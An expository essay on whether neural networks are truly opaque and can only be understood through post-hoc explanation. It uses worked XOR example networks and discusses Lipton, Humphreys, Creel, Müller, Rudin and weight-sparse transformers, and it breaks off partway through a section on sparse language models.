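# Whether truly opaque AI systems exist, and whether they can only be understood through post-hoc explanation

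## Transparency and explanation after the fact

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", to a person who cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output. People most often say this about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, image classifiers, and much medical and financial prediction. The engineers who build a network can record its inputs and outputs but often cannot explain how one led to the other. Some people conclude that certain AI systems will always be opaque to everyone, and that the most anyone can have is a post-hoc explanation. This is an account of a finished system, or of one of its outputs, that need not describe the mechanism.

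That conclusion conflates several claims. Separating them requires some knowledge of what a network is and what people have meant by explaining one.

### How a network computes and how training sets its weights

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. The simplest choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit (relu), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. With relu, this unit would output 0.87.

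The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The bend in relu is important because without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums would reduce to one weighted sum, and a network with many layers could do nothing that a one-layer network couldn't.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out as small random numbers. The programmer supplies examples with the right answers attached, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

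new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over the examples until the loss is low.

No one writes down the rule that a trained network follows. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that hidden layers are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output layer must produce for each input, but not what the other layers should do. So an engineer can read every weight in a trained network and rerun the whole calculation, yet have no idea what a particular weight of, say, −0.0173 contributes.

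### Two alarms with the same behaviour

A small example shows what knowing a system's mechanism adds to knowing its behaviour. Suppose an alarm should ring when exactly one of two on/off sensors is on. If 1 means a sensor is on, 0 means it is off, and an output of 1 means the alarm rings, this function is "exclusive or", or XOR.

A single weighted sum cannot do the job. Switching on the second sensor has to raise the output when the first sensor is off and lower it when the first is on, and one fixed weight cannot do both. (Jurafsky and Martin credit the proof, for a single unit, to Minsky and Papert in 1969.) Two hidden units are enough. Network A is the solution that *Deep Feedforward Networks* works through:

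A = relu(x1 + x2) − 2 · relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B is just as small:

B = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

There are only four possible inputs, so a reader can check all of them.

| x1, x2 | relu(x1+x2) | relu(x1+x2−1) | Output of A | relu(x1−x2) | relu(x2−x1) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
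| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both sensors off, every hidden unit in both networks gives 0 and the alarm stays silent. With only the second sensor on, A's first hidden unit gives 1 and its second gives 0, so A outputs 1. In B, x1 − x2 is −1, which relu turns into 0, and x2 − x1 is 1, so B also outputs 1. With only the first sensor on, A's hidden units give the same values as before and B's two units swap values, so both networks again output 1. With both sensors on, A subtracts 2 from 2 and outputs 0. B also outputs 0, because both differences are 0.

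The two networks give the same output on every row but compute it differently. Network A adds up how many sensors are on, and its second hidden unit cancels the total when it reaches two. Network B never forms a total. One of its hidden units responds to "first on, second off" and the other to the reverse. Someone who could see only A's hidden units could tell "both on" from "both off", but not which sensor was on when only one was. B's hidden units would show which one was on, but would look the same for "both on" and "both off".

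This can matter in practice if, for example, a wiring fault makes each sensor read 0.5. Network A then computes relu(1) − 2 · relu(0) = 1 and the alarm rings, while Network B computes 0 + 0 = 0 and the alarm stays silent. A tester who tried all four proper inputs would have found no difference between the networks.

A trained network is harder to understand than these two formulas. As *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes, gradient descent could arrive at other, equivalent solutions to XOR, depending on the starting weights, and the weights it finds are rarely whole numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trains a small network on the same function and splits the task of explaining its mechanism into identifying the algorithm the network runs and locating where in the network each step takes place. Although XOR fits in a table of four rows, the researchers listed 56 candidate algorithms,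 built from logic gates to a depth of three.

### Lipton's two questions

By the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers were publishing many methods for making models "interpretable", mostly without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted these methods by which of two questions they answer. Transparency concerns "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" Working through the table above answers the first question for both alarms. A display reading "sensors disagree" would answer the second, and it would be equally correct for network A and network B.

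Transparency itself comes in three kinds for Lipton, according to whether one considers the whole model, its parts or the way it came about.

*Simulatability* applies to a model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Networks A and B easily meet this standard. A network with a billion weights does not, because a single pass through it would take nearly 32 years at one multiplication a second. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, though human capacity is limited enough that people could only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction, since a decision tree can have a huge number of branches but only a short path from root to leaf. No type of model is inherently simulatable,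 because a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In network A, one such meaning is "the number of sensors that are on." The requirement rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton warns against trusting a part's intuitive meaning without checking it. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so the weight doesn't reflect the effect of vaccination alone.

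*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. The alarm shows that a model can have this kind of transparency and still be useless. *Deep Feedforward Networks* finds that fitting a plain linear model to the four rows gives two weights of 0 and a bias of one half, so the model outputs 0.5 whatever the sensors do.

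Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed their meanings. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges them as levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can run network A in their head, but if its weights had come from gradient descent, nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that training would find them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, this definition would cover any neural network with published weights, including those most often criticized as opaque.

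### Four ways of explaining after the fact

Lipton lists four common forms of post-hoc explanation.

The first kind of post-hoc explanation Lipton discusses is text. He describes work in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on explanations from human players, puts a strategy into words. This explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what the first model does. Lipton places the reasons people give for their own decisions in the same category.

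Researchers use visualisation to try to show what a model has learned. In one well-known case, they altered an image step by step to increase the activity of chosen hidden units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training set contained so many animals.

A local explanation covers a single input and others similar to it. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, though Lipton cautions that changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Another method fits a simple linear model to imitate the complicated one near a single input. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate model.

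The last form is explanation by example. A system that classifies a tumour as malignant might show the most similar past cases, with similarity measured by the activity of the system's hidden units.

All four have an attraction that transparency lacks: nobody has to replace an accurate model with a simpler one to get them.

Lipton himself says that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to establish what particular parameters do, which is a question about mechanism. Explanation by example shows this overlap in the two alarm networks. Suppose only the second sensor is on, and we ask for the most similar other case. In network A, the case with only the first sensor on produces identical hidden values, so the answer is another ringing alarm. In network B, the nearest cases are the two in which the alarm is silent (at a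 distance of 1, against about 1.4 for the other ringing case). This result is useless for explaining why B rang, but it is a rather good clue to how B differs from A internally.

### Fixing the claim

Lipton's main demand is that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. They can show directly that a model is transparent in some sense, but if they claim that a post-hoc explanation helps, they should name an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

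The familiar claim that linear models, unlike neural networks, are interpretable fails this test. It is true of algorithmic transparency, but it can be false of simulatability when the linear model has enough inputs, and of decomposability when engineers have heavily processed those inputs. A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) charged the critics of interpretability research with the same fault as its supporters, since both sides argue over a word they have not defined.

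The claim that some AI systems are beyond understanding also needs to be split into three questions. One is whether truly opaque systems exist, meaning systems whose mechanism no human investigator could work out with any amount of time, tools and effort. A person may understand a mechanism without carrying out every multiplication, so the fact that nobody can simulate a billion weights by hand does not prove that a system is opaque.

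Today, a system that no one will ever understand looks the same as one that no one has understood yet. As with the two alarms, an observer who sees only the behaviour can miss a great deal.

Post-hoc explanations can fail to show what a model relies on, which matters most to people who have no other way to understand it. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may come to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on similar test pictures. A saliency map that highlighted the ball in each picture would look reassuring, but the people checking it would still not know that the classifier was relying on colour.

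## What it means for a system to be truly opaque

People call a system opaque when its owner keeps it secret, when they lack the mathematics to understand it, or when no expert has yet worked out what it is doing. We would be permanently limited to post-hoc explanation only if no human could ever work the system out, which none of these conditions establishes. The usual starting point for distinguishing these claims is a pair of definitions by the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

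### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys defined opacity in his 2009 paper *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*. He was writing about scientific simulations, but Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls his definition the earliest and most frequently cited one in the debate about AI.

In the plain sense, a process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the steps and parts that X would have to know about in order to understand the process. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Write E for the set of relevant elements and K for the set of things X knows:

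- plain opacity: K does not contain all of E at time t
- essential opacity: K could not contain all of E at any time, in any circumstances that X's nature allows

Because of the word "all", one missing element is enough for plain opacity, so nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everyone. Plain opacity can also be temporary. The alarm networks A and B were opaque to a reader who had seen only when the alarm rang, but stopped being opaque once that reader had worked through the table of hidden values.

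The 2009 definition of essential opacity does not mention a time. A 2011 wording, which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, does, but the difference matters little because human nature does not change over short periods. The equipment people have does change, so it matters a good deal whether the definition takes equipment into account.

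### Relevant to whom?

Humphreys left the term "epistemically relevant element" vague. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests that an element is a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change in the system's state. An element is epistemically relevant to an agent who can cite it to explain another element or the final output.

Different people need to know different elements of a system. Zednik uses an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a bank's loan-risk system. A teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on to the back office. The engineers who maintain the system need to know about the variables between input and output, because they have to change them. So the system can be transparent to the teller and opaque to the engineers, even though the engineers know far more about it.

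Zednik also denies that opacity is just ignorance of the weights, which engineers can normally look up. Many deep networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to individual weights, and explaining what the network does usually requires referring to those representations. In network A, for instance, the useful element is the number of sensors that are on.

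If each person picks their own relevant elements, anyone can stop a system from being opaque to them by asking to know less about it. The teller's satisfaction doesn't show whether anybody can understand how the system works. To answer that question, the relevant elements have to be the parts and steps that produce the output, described at a level that explains it, and X has to include everyone who might try to understand the system.

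X should include groups as well as individuals. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Humphreys on processes so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them. Humphreys is right to mention groups, because no single engineer knows every part of an airliner, yet nobody concludes that airliners are beyond human understanding. Creel objects to the mention of speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow live, but a person can inspect it afterwards.

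### How impossible is "impossible"?

Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as "practically impossible". Time, money and computing power, among other things, limit what an agent can know, so better analytic techniques can make fewer things impossible to know. On this reading, enough funding could eliminate some cases of essential opacity, which makes it hard to see why Humphreys would attribute the problem to the agent's *nature*.

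At the other extreme, one could call a system opaque only if it were logically impossible for anyone to know its elements. I doubt many people would claim this of a neural network, since every number in it is recorded.

 True opacity lies between the two: it has to follow from the limits of human minds, however much time, money and equipment people have.

Greif stresses that essential opacity, defined through "the nature of X", is a relation between a real agent X and a real process. The opacity is essential only to the extent that the agent has no realistic way to overcome its limits. Humphreys himself considered that some computer-based science might be closed to humans but open to AI systems. The same process would then be essentially opaque to humans but not to AI systems. Calling a system "essentially opaque" is therefore incomplete without naming the agent.

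Greif's word "realistic" makes essential opacity weaker than true opacity, which could not end when investigators gain new means. Investigators a century from now may have means that nobody can realistically get today, so a system could be essentially opaque in Greif's sense in 2026 but not in 2126.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Much of what people call opacity falls well short of true opacity. Jenna Burrell's widely cited 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three kinds, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Opacity is intentional when someone deliberately conceals how the system works, and illiterate when only people with technical training can follow it. Intrinsic opacity comes from scale, because machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and human reasoning does not work that way.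 Only intrinsic opacity remains once a competent reader has the complete file. Even then, the mismatch between machine optimisation and human reasoning does not prove that nobody can translate between them.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training to look at what remains opaque to skilled people, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code, as written, produces the result. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Someone who knows that network A adds up the sensors and cancels the total at two has functional knowledge. An engineer who traces how the lines of a program do this has structural knowledge. Only someone with run knowledge would know that a wiring fault fed in 0.5 twice last Tuesday.

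People can have one of these without the others, and things other than machine learning can get in the way. Creel's example is the climate model, which scientists assemble from sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. To make the sub-models work together, programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical rationale. After enough fixes, the model may no longer run the algorithm it appears to follow, even though people wrote all of the code.

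The missing knowledge can matter a great deal. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to help choose which particle collisions to keep, about 100 out of 600 million each second. Some object because they want to be able to check why an algorithm throws a collision away. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where opacity cannot be eliminated, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature, since partial transparency may be available and useful even when full transparency is unavailable.

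### Müller's deep opacity

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know how a system reached its result but the institution using it could find out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when even the best expert cannot possibly remove it. Müller's argument for deep opacity concerns something other than true opacity, although the definition sounds like it.

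In an argument about privacy, Müller says that nobody can justify the claim that a dataset reveals nothing personal. Analysts can know what a particular method extracts from the data today, but not what a future method might extract or what the data might reveal when combined with another dataset. People have repeatedly released databases they thought were safe, only for someone to find a clever way to identify the individuals in them.

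That may be right, but we could still know exactly how a system works. Suppose a family keeps a log of every time the alarm with network A rings. Every step of the network is visible. Yet a burglar might one day combine the log with other records to work out when the family goes on holiday, and nobody can list everything else that someone might learn from it. Conversely, a large network trained only on random arithmetic problems would contain no personal information for a future method to find, but its makers might still not understand how it works.

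"Cannot possibly" is also too strong for privacy. Müller mentions differential privacy, a family of techniques that add noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. In one version, a coin toss decides whether each respondent answers truthfully or at random. If 30% of people have some trait, 40% will say yes (15% from the truthful half and 25% from the random half). A yes raises the probability that the respondent has the trait from 30% to about 56%. No method can get more than that out of the answer alone, which shows that people can sometimes prove a limit on techniques nobody has invented yet.

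Müller's standard opacity is the category that concerns mechanism, but the paper describes it inconsistently. At one point standard opacity includes what experts can know "even after research". Shortly afterwards, Müller contrasts deep opacity with a kind that an expert analyst can overcome. The inconsistency matters because people disagree about whether experts can overcome it.

### A ladder of opacity

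If we order the kinds of opacity by what it would take to remove them, they form a ladder.

| Rung | Who cannot follow the mechanism | What would change that | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Everyone except the owner | Disclosure | A proprietary credit score with a simple formula |
| Technical | People without the training | Teaching | The same formula after publication |
| Too large to take in | Anyone working unaided | Time, notes and a computer | A huge decision tree |
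| Not yet understood | Every expert today | Successful research | A large language model; a human brain |
| Truly opaque | Every human being, with any tools | Nothing | Disputed |

A proprietary credit score can be opaque to applicants even though the company's staff fully understand it. But a system can be opaque at more than one level. If the score comes from a large neural network, applicants may learn from disclosure only that the company's own engineers do not know how it works.

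Each branch of a huge decision tree for medical diagnosis has a plain meaning. Nobody can hold the whole tree in their head, but a computer can find every path that leads to a given diagnosis or count the branches that depend on age, so understanding the tree is only a matter of work.

A *large language model*, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is different because its parts don't come with assigned meanings. No researcher has a complete account of the algorithm such a model learned.

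A *human brain* is on the same rung, but it is harder to study because nobody can measure the strength of every connection in a living person's brain or run it again from exactly the same state. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, argues that people are beginning to struggle with neural networks in much the way they struggle with brains, and that this may be a normal feature of complex systems. The comparison leaves out the enormous advantage of having every weight in a network on file. Some philosophers would put the mind on the top rung. Their view, mysterianism, is that the mind is part of nature but humans may lack the capacity to understand it. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, complains that the label makes people like him and Noam Chomsky sound like mystics. Even if they are right about minds, showing the same of networks would take a separate argument.

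"Truly opaque" must mean the top rung, because on every other rung something could still produce an account of the mechanism. The top rung is hard to distinguish from the one just below it. In 1950 nobody could read Linear A or Linear B, two scripts from the Bronze Age Aegean. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, but Linear A is still unread. An observer in 1950 could not have told from the state of scholarship which of the two would be deciphered.

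### Does a computer's help count?

Anyone who studies a network with billions of weights will need a computer, and perhaps another AI system, but that alone seems a poor reason to deny that the result is human understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Mathematicians know the strategy of the proof and why checking those cases is sufficient, though they leave the checking to machines. On Humphreys's definition, the proof is opaque to them if every check is a relevant element, but not if the relevant elements are the strategy and the reason the checks work. The second reading seems more sensible, just as a person can understand long division without having done every possible sum.

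Help from an AI system is acceptable on similar terms. Suppose an AI system reports that network A's second hidden unit cancels the total when both sensors are on. An engineer can test this by removing the unit. If the report is right, the output should change from 0 to 2 when both sensors are on and stay the same in the other three cases. This is what happens. The engineer now understands that part of the mechanism, regardless of where the idea came from.

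Suppose instead that the AI system reports only that it has examined a network and found it sound, or produces an account of ten million steps that nobody can condense. The engineer then has testimony. It may be excellent testimony, but it is not an understanding of the mechanism. If every attempt to explain some system to people had to end this way, the system would be truly opaque to human beings even though a machine had mastered it. (Equipment that changed the investigator's own mind would be a harder case, because then X would no longer have the same nature.)

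### The case that there is no mystery

Some researchers deny that neural networks are mysterious at all. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people who call networks black boxes are applying mysterianism to a known mechanism, which is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". Their premises are as follows:

- We know the mechanistic structure of networks, because we designed and built them.
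- We know what they are for.
- We know the mathematical function that they are asked to approximate.
- All computational systems behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and experts grasp their computational properties all the same.

They conclude that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted it to sell AI through mystification.

People can understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys equations that a physics student can write down, but its swings soon become unpredictable because tiny differences in the starting position grow. So when a network surprises its makers, that does not prove they fail to understand its mechanism. Müller's abstract conflates unpredictability with a lack of understanding by defining deep opacity as the impossibility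 of knowing what a system might do.

The term "mechanistic structure" is a problem because, as Creel points out, a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms: one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. People write only the first. Ratti reports that Humphreys makes a similar distinction, in which humans build the hardware, software and architecture while the computer constructs the details of the internal representations.

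The two alarms, networks A and B, have the same architecture, purpose and target function. Someone could therefore know everything that Guest and colleagues list and still not know whether an alarm counts its sensors or compares them, or what it would do with the faulty wiring. A network may also learn a different function from the one engineers want it to approximate, like the classifier that labels anything orange a basketball.

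Guest and colleagues could reply that engineers know the weights too. This is a good reply for the alarms, since anyone can work out the algorithm from the weights in a few minutes. But engineers who have the weights of a large network still have to work out its algorithm, just as archaeologists can copy every sign on a Linear A tablet without knowing what it says.

Other versions of the denial have the same problem. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* relies on a mathematical theory of deep learning by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. A general theory can explain a lot about how networks train and behave, but it isn't enough to tell an engineer what one particular network has learned. An article in Communications of the ACM calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box" and adds that people can't force the results into familiar concepts. People explain things with familiar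 concepts, so this comes close to conceding that deep learning is opaque, though it leaves open whether people could form new concepts.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as saying in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Gao works for a company that sells AI, so the charge of salesmanship could apply to him. But he also did early work on trying to understand networks, and it is not obvious that ignorance is good for sales. A bank, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator to accept a loan system that its own supplier could not explain.

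AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, the summary of a recorded talk, treats it as a puzzle that designers call a neural network opaque even though they know the data, the training algorithm and everything that goes on inside the network. Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, are among the philosophers who have recently worked on this problem. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, concludes that Humphreys's opacity applies to some forms of machine learning but is only part of the cause of the difficulties scientists report. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. "It counts the sensors" is a description of this kind, and nobody has a complete one for a large language model.

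The word "currently" places the problem among things not yet understood, and Guest and colleagues give no good reason to classify it differently. Their argument is stronger against true opacity. People who study a network can read every weight, rerun any calculation and remove any part to see what happens, while brain researchers have no comparable access. This is a fair reason to expect progress, but it doesn't guarantee that we will ever understand networks completely, because the weights might still encode an algorithm too complicated for any human to follow.

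## What it means to be understandable only after the fact

People who call a network truly opaque often add that it can be understood only post hoc. This can mean that understanding must wait until training is over, must wait until the output has appeared, or must bypass the mechanism. Only the last of these would set opaque systems apart from ordinary ones.

### After training

A network's weights start out random, so the rule it will follow does not exist before training. The rule a simple model will follow doesn't exist before training either. An engineer who fits a decision tree to hospital records cannot say which question will come first until the program has run, but can read the finished tree in a minute.

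Some neural networks don't need to be explained after the fact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions Tracr, a program that converts human-written instructions into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind large language models). Whoever wrote the instructions knows the algorithm before the network exists. But nobody trains these networks, so they aren't learned systems.

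Reverse engineering also begins with a finished network. If researchers recover the network's algorithm, they understand its mechanism, even though they learned it after the fact. A network that can be understood "only post hoc" in this sense can still be completely transparent.

### After the output

A stronger claim is that people can explain what a system did but cannot predict what it will do. Anyone with a copy of a network can predict its output by running the copy, so the claim is interesting only if it means that people cannot predict the output from an explanation.

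An explanation given after the fact is of little use if it would have fitted any outcome. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's short credit history, then approves someone with an equally short history and says that a good income made up for it. A third applicant can't tell from these explanations what to expect.

Knowing a model's mechanism often helps predict its behavior. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains how a small language model trained on Python code closes a list with one bracket or two. One part of the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later part checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 symbols but only 0.05 over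 40, which is less than one open bracket averages over 10. So a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list had the opposite effect, making the model close the list with two brackets.

People can understand a mechanism without being able to predict what it will do, as with the double pendulum. So a system that people can explain only in hindsight is not necessarily opaque.

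### Around the mechanism

The substantive claim is that people can understand a system only through an account that leaves out how it works. It has two premises:

- No human could ever obtain a mechanistic account of the system.
- Humans can obtain a post-hoc account of it that is adequate for some stated purpose.

The premise about mechanism is the same claim as true opacity. The premise about post-hoc accounts does not follow from it, because a system whose mechanism cannot be understood may also behave in ways that cannot be summarised.

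A box with 20 switches and one lamp has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible switch settings. The lamp can be on or off for each setting, so the box could behave in 2^1,048,576 different ways. There are fewer than 2^10,001 possible explanations of up to 10,000 bits, which is about 200 words of plain text. Even if an explanation only has to predict the lamp correctly for 90% of settings, each one fits at most about 2^492,000 behaviours. Together they fit at most about 2^502,000, a vanishingly small share of the total. For almost every possible box, then, no explanation of that length predicts the lamp correctly for even 90% of settings.

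If the box looks up its answers in a table, it isn't truly opaque, because its mechanism is easy to state. It shows only that a usable summary of behaviour may not exist. There is more hope of finding one for real networks, because people train them on tasks that contain patterns. "It labels most pictures of dogs as dogs" may be a true summary of an image classifier, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to know which dogs it will miss.

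Anyone who says that a system is understandable only post hoc therefore has to provide evidence for both premises. If nobody could obtain either a mechanistic account or an adequate summary, the system would not be understandable at all. People might still trust it because of its good record, without understanding anything about it.

### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Another objection to the word "only" is that, even if a network is opaque, its builder chose to use it. If an interpretable model would have done the job equally well, people have to rely on post-hoc explanations because of that choice.

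In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that builders should use inherently interpretable models in areas such as bail, lending and medicine. People can follow these models without a second, explanatory model. She prefers them partly because she thinks any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data form a table of meaningful quantities such as age or number of missed payments. On data like these, she says, deep networks often do no better than much simpler methods once analysts have prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained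 more from reading the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that black-box and interpretable models performed equally well on the contest data.

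Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
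3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Anyone can apply the list in their head and argue with it. A defence lawyer would quickly see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. Mistakes are harder to spot in a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, as Rudin supposes, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, of COMPAS questionnaires would have at least one error among their 130 answers.

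CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a fourth "if" rule would have to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

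Sellers have a reason to avoid interpretable models, since it is hard to charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well.

COMPAS is weak evidence about complex systems, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the company published the formula, so its opacity comes from secrecy. The comparison gives courts a good reason to drop a secret formula, but it doesn't show that a few rules could replace a large neural network.

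### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin also has a general argument for expecting simple models to work. Take a family of models F and a small tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set*, which shares its name with a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

R(ε) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε

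More than one model usually fits a finite dataset well, so this set may be large. Rudin argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to read. As evidence, she points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She credits a more formal version of this argument to her work with Semenova and Parr.

This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not prove that one exists, because the set can be infinite without containing anything simpler. In network A, an engineer can double the weights going into a hidden unit and halve the weight coming out, and the output stays the same. Repeating this with other numbers gives infinitely many networks that solve XOR perfectly, but none of them is a plain linear model, which cannot compute XOR. A more varied family of models helps, such as one that also includes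 logical rules like "ring if the sensors disagree".

The argument is most convincing when the outcome is noisy. Whether a 22-year-old will be arrested depends on many things that no court database records, so even the best model will often be wrong, and a crude one can perform almost as well. A photograph of a sparrow usually contains enough information to identify the bird, so a good network can outperform a crude rule by much more. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound files.

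Lipton raises a further problem that applies even to data other than images or speech. In his work on medical records, linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with heavily processed inputs. In such cases, the complexity has moved from the model into its inputs.

### Image classifiers that compare parts

For images, Rudin's group builds the explanation into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues add a final "prototype layer", which during training picks out typical parts of the training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, the network finds parts that resemble its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. It classified one photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat, feathers and abdomen resembled those of sparrows in the training pictures. The explanation describes how the network reaches its answer, rather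 than being constructed afterwards. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

However, these models are transparent only in their last layer. An ordinary deep network still turns the pixels into the quantities that layer compares. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched this throat to that one, but not what made the two count as similar. The display may look just as convincing if the network is really matching the green background.

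### Language models with most weights removed

No one has a short list of rules for continuing an arbitrary piece of text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. Their transformers, including the one that counted brackets, are *weight-sparse*, meaning most of their weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remained. A network with so few connections is less able to spread one concept over many units.

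The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 (roughly 86% probability on the right answer) with everything outside it held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted code equally well.

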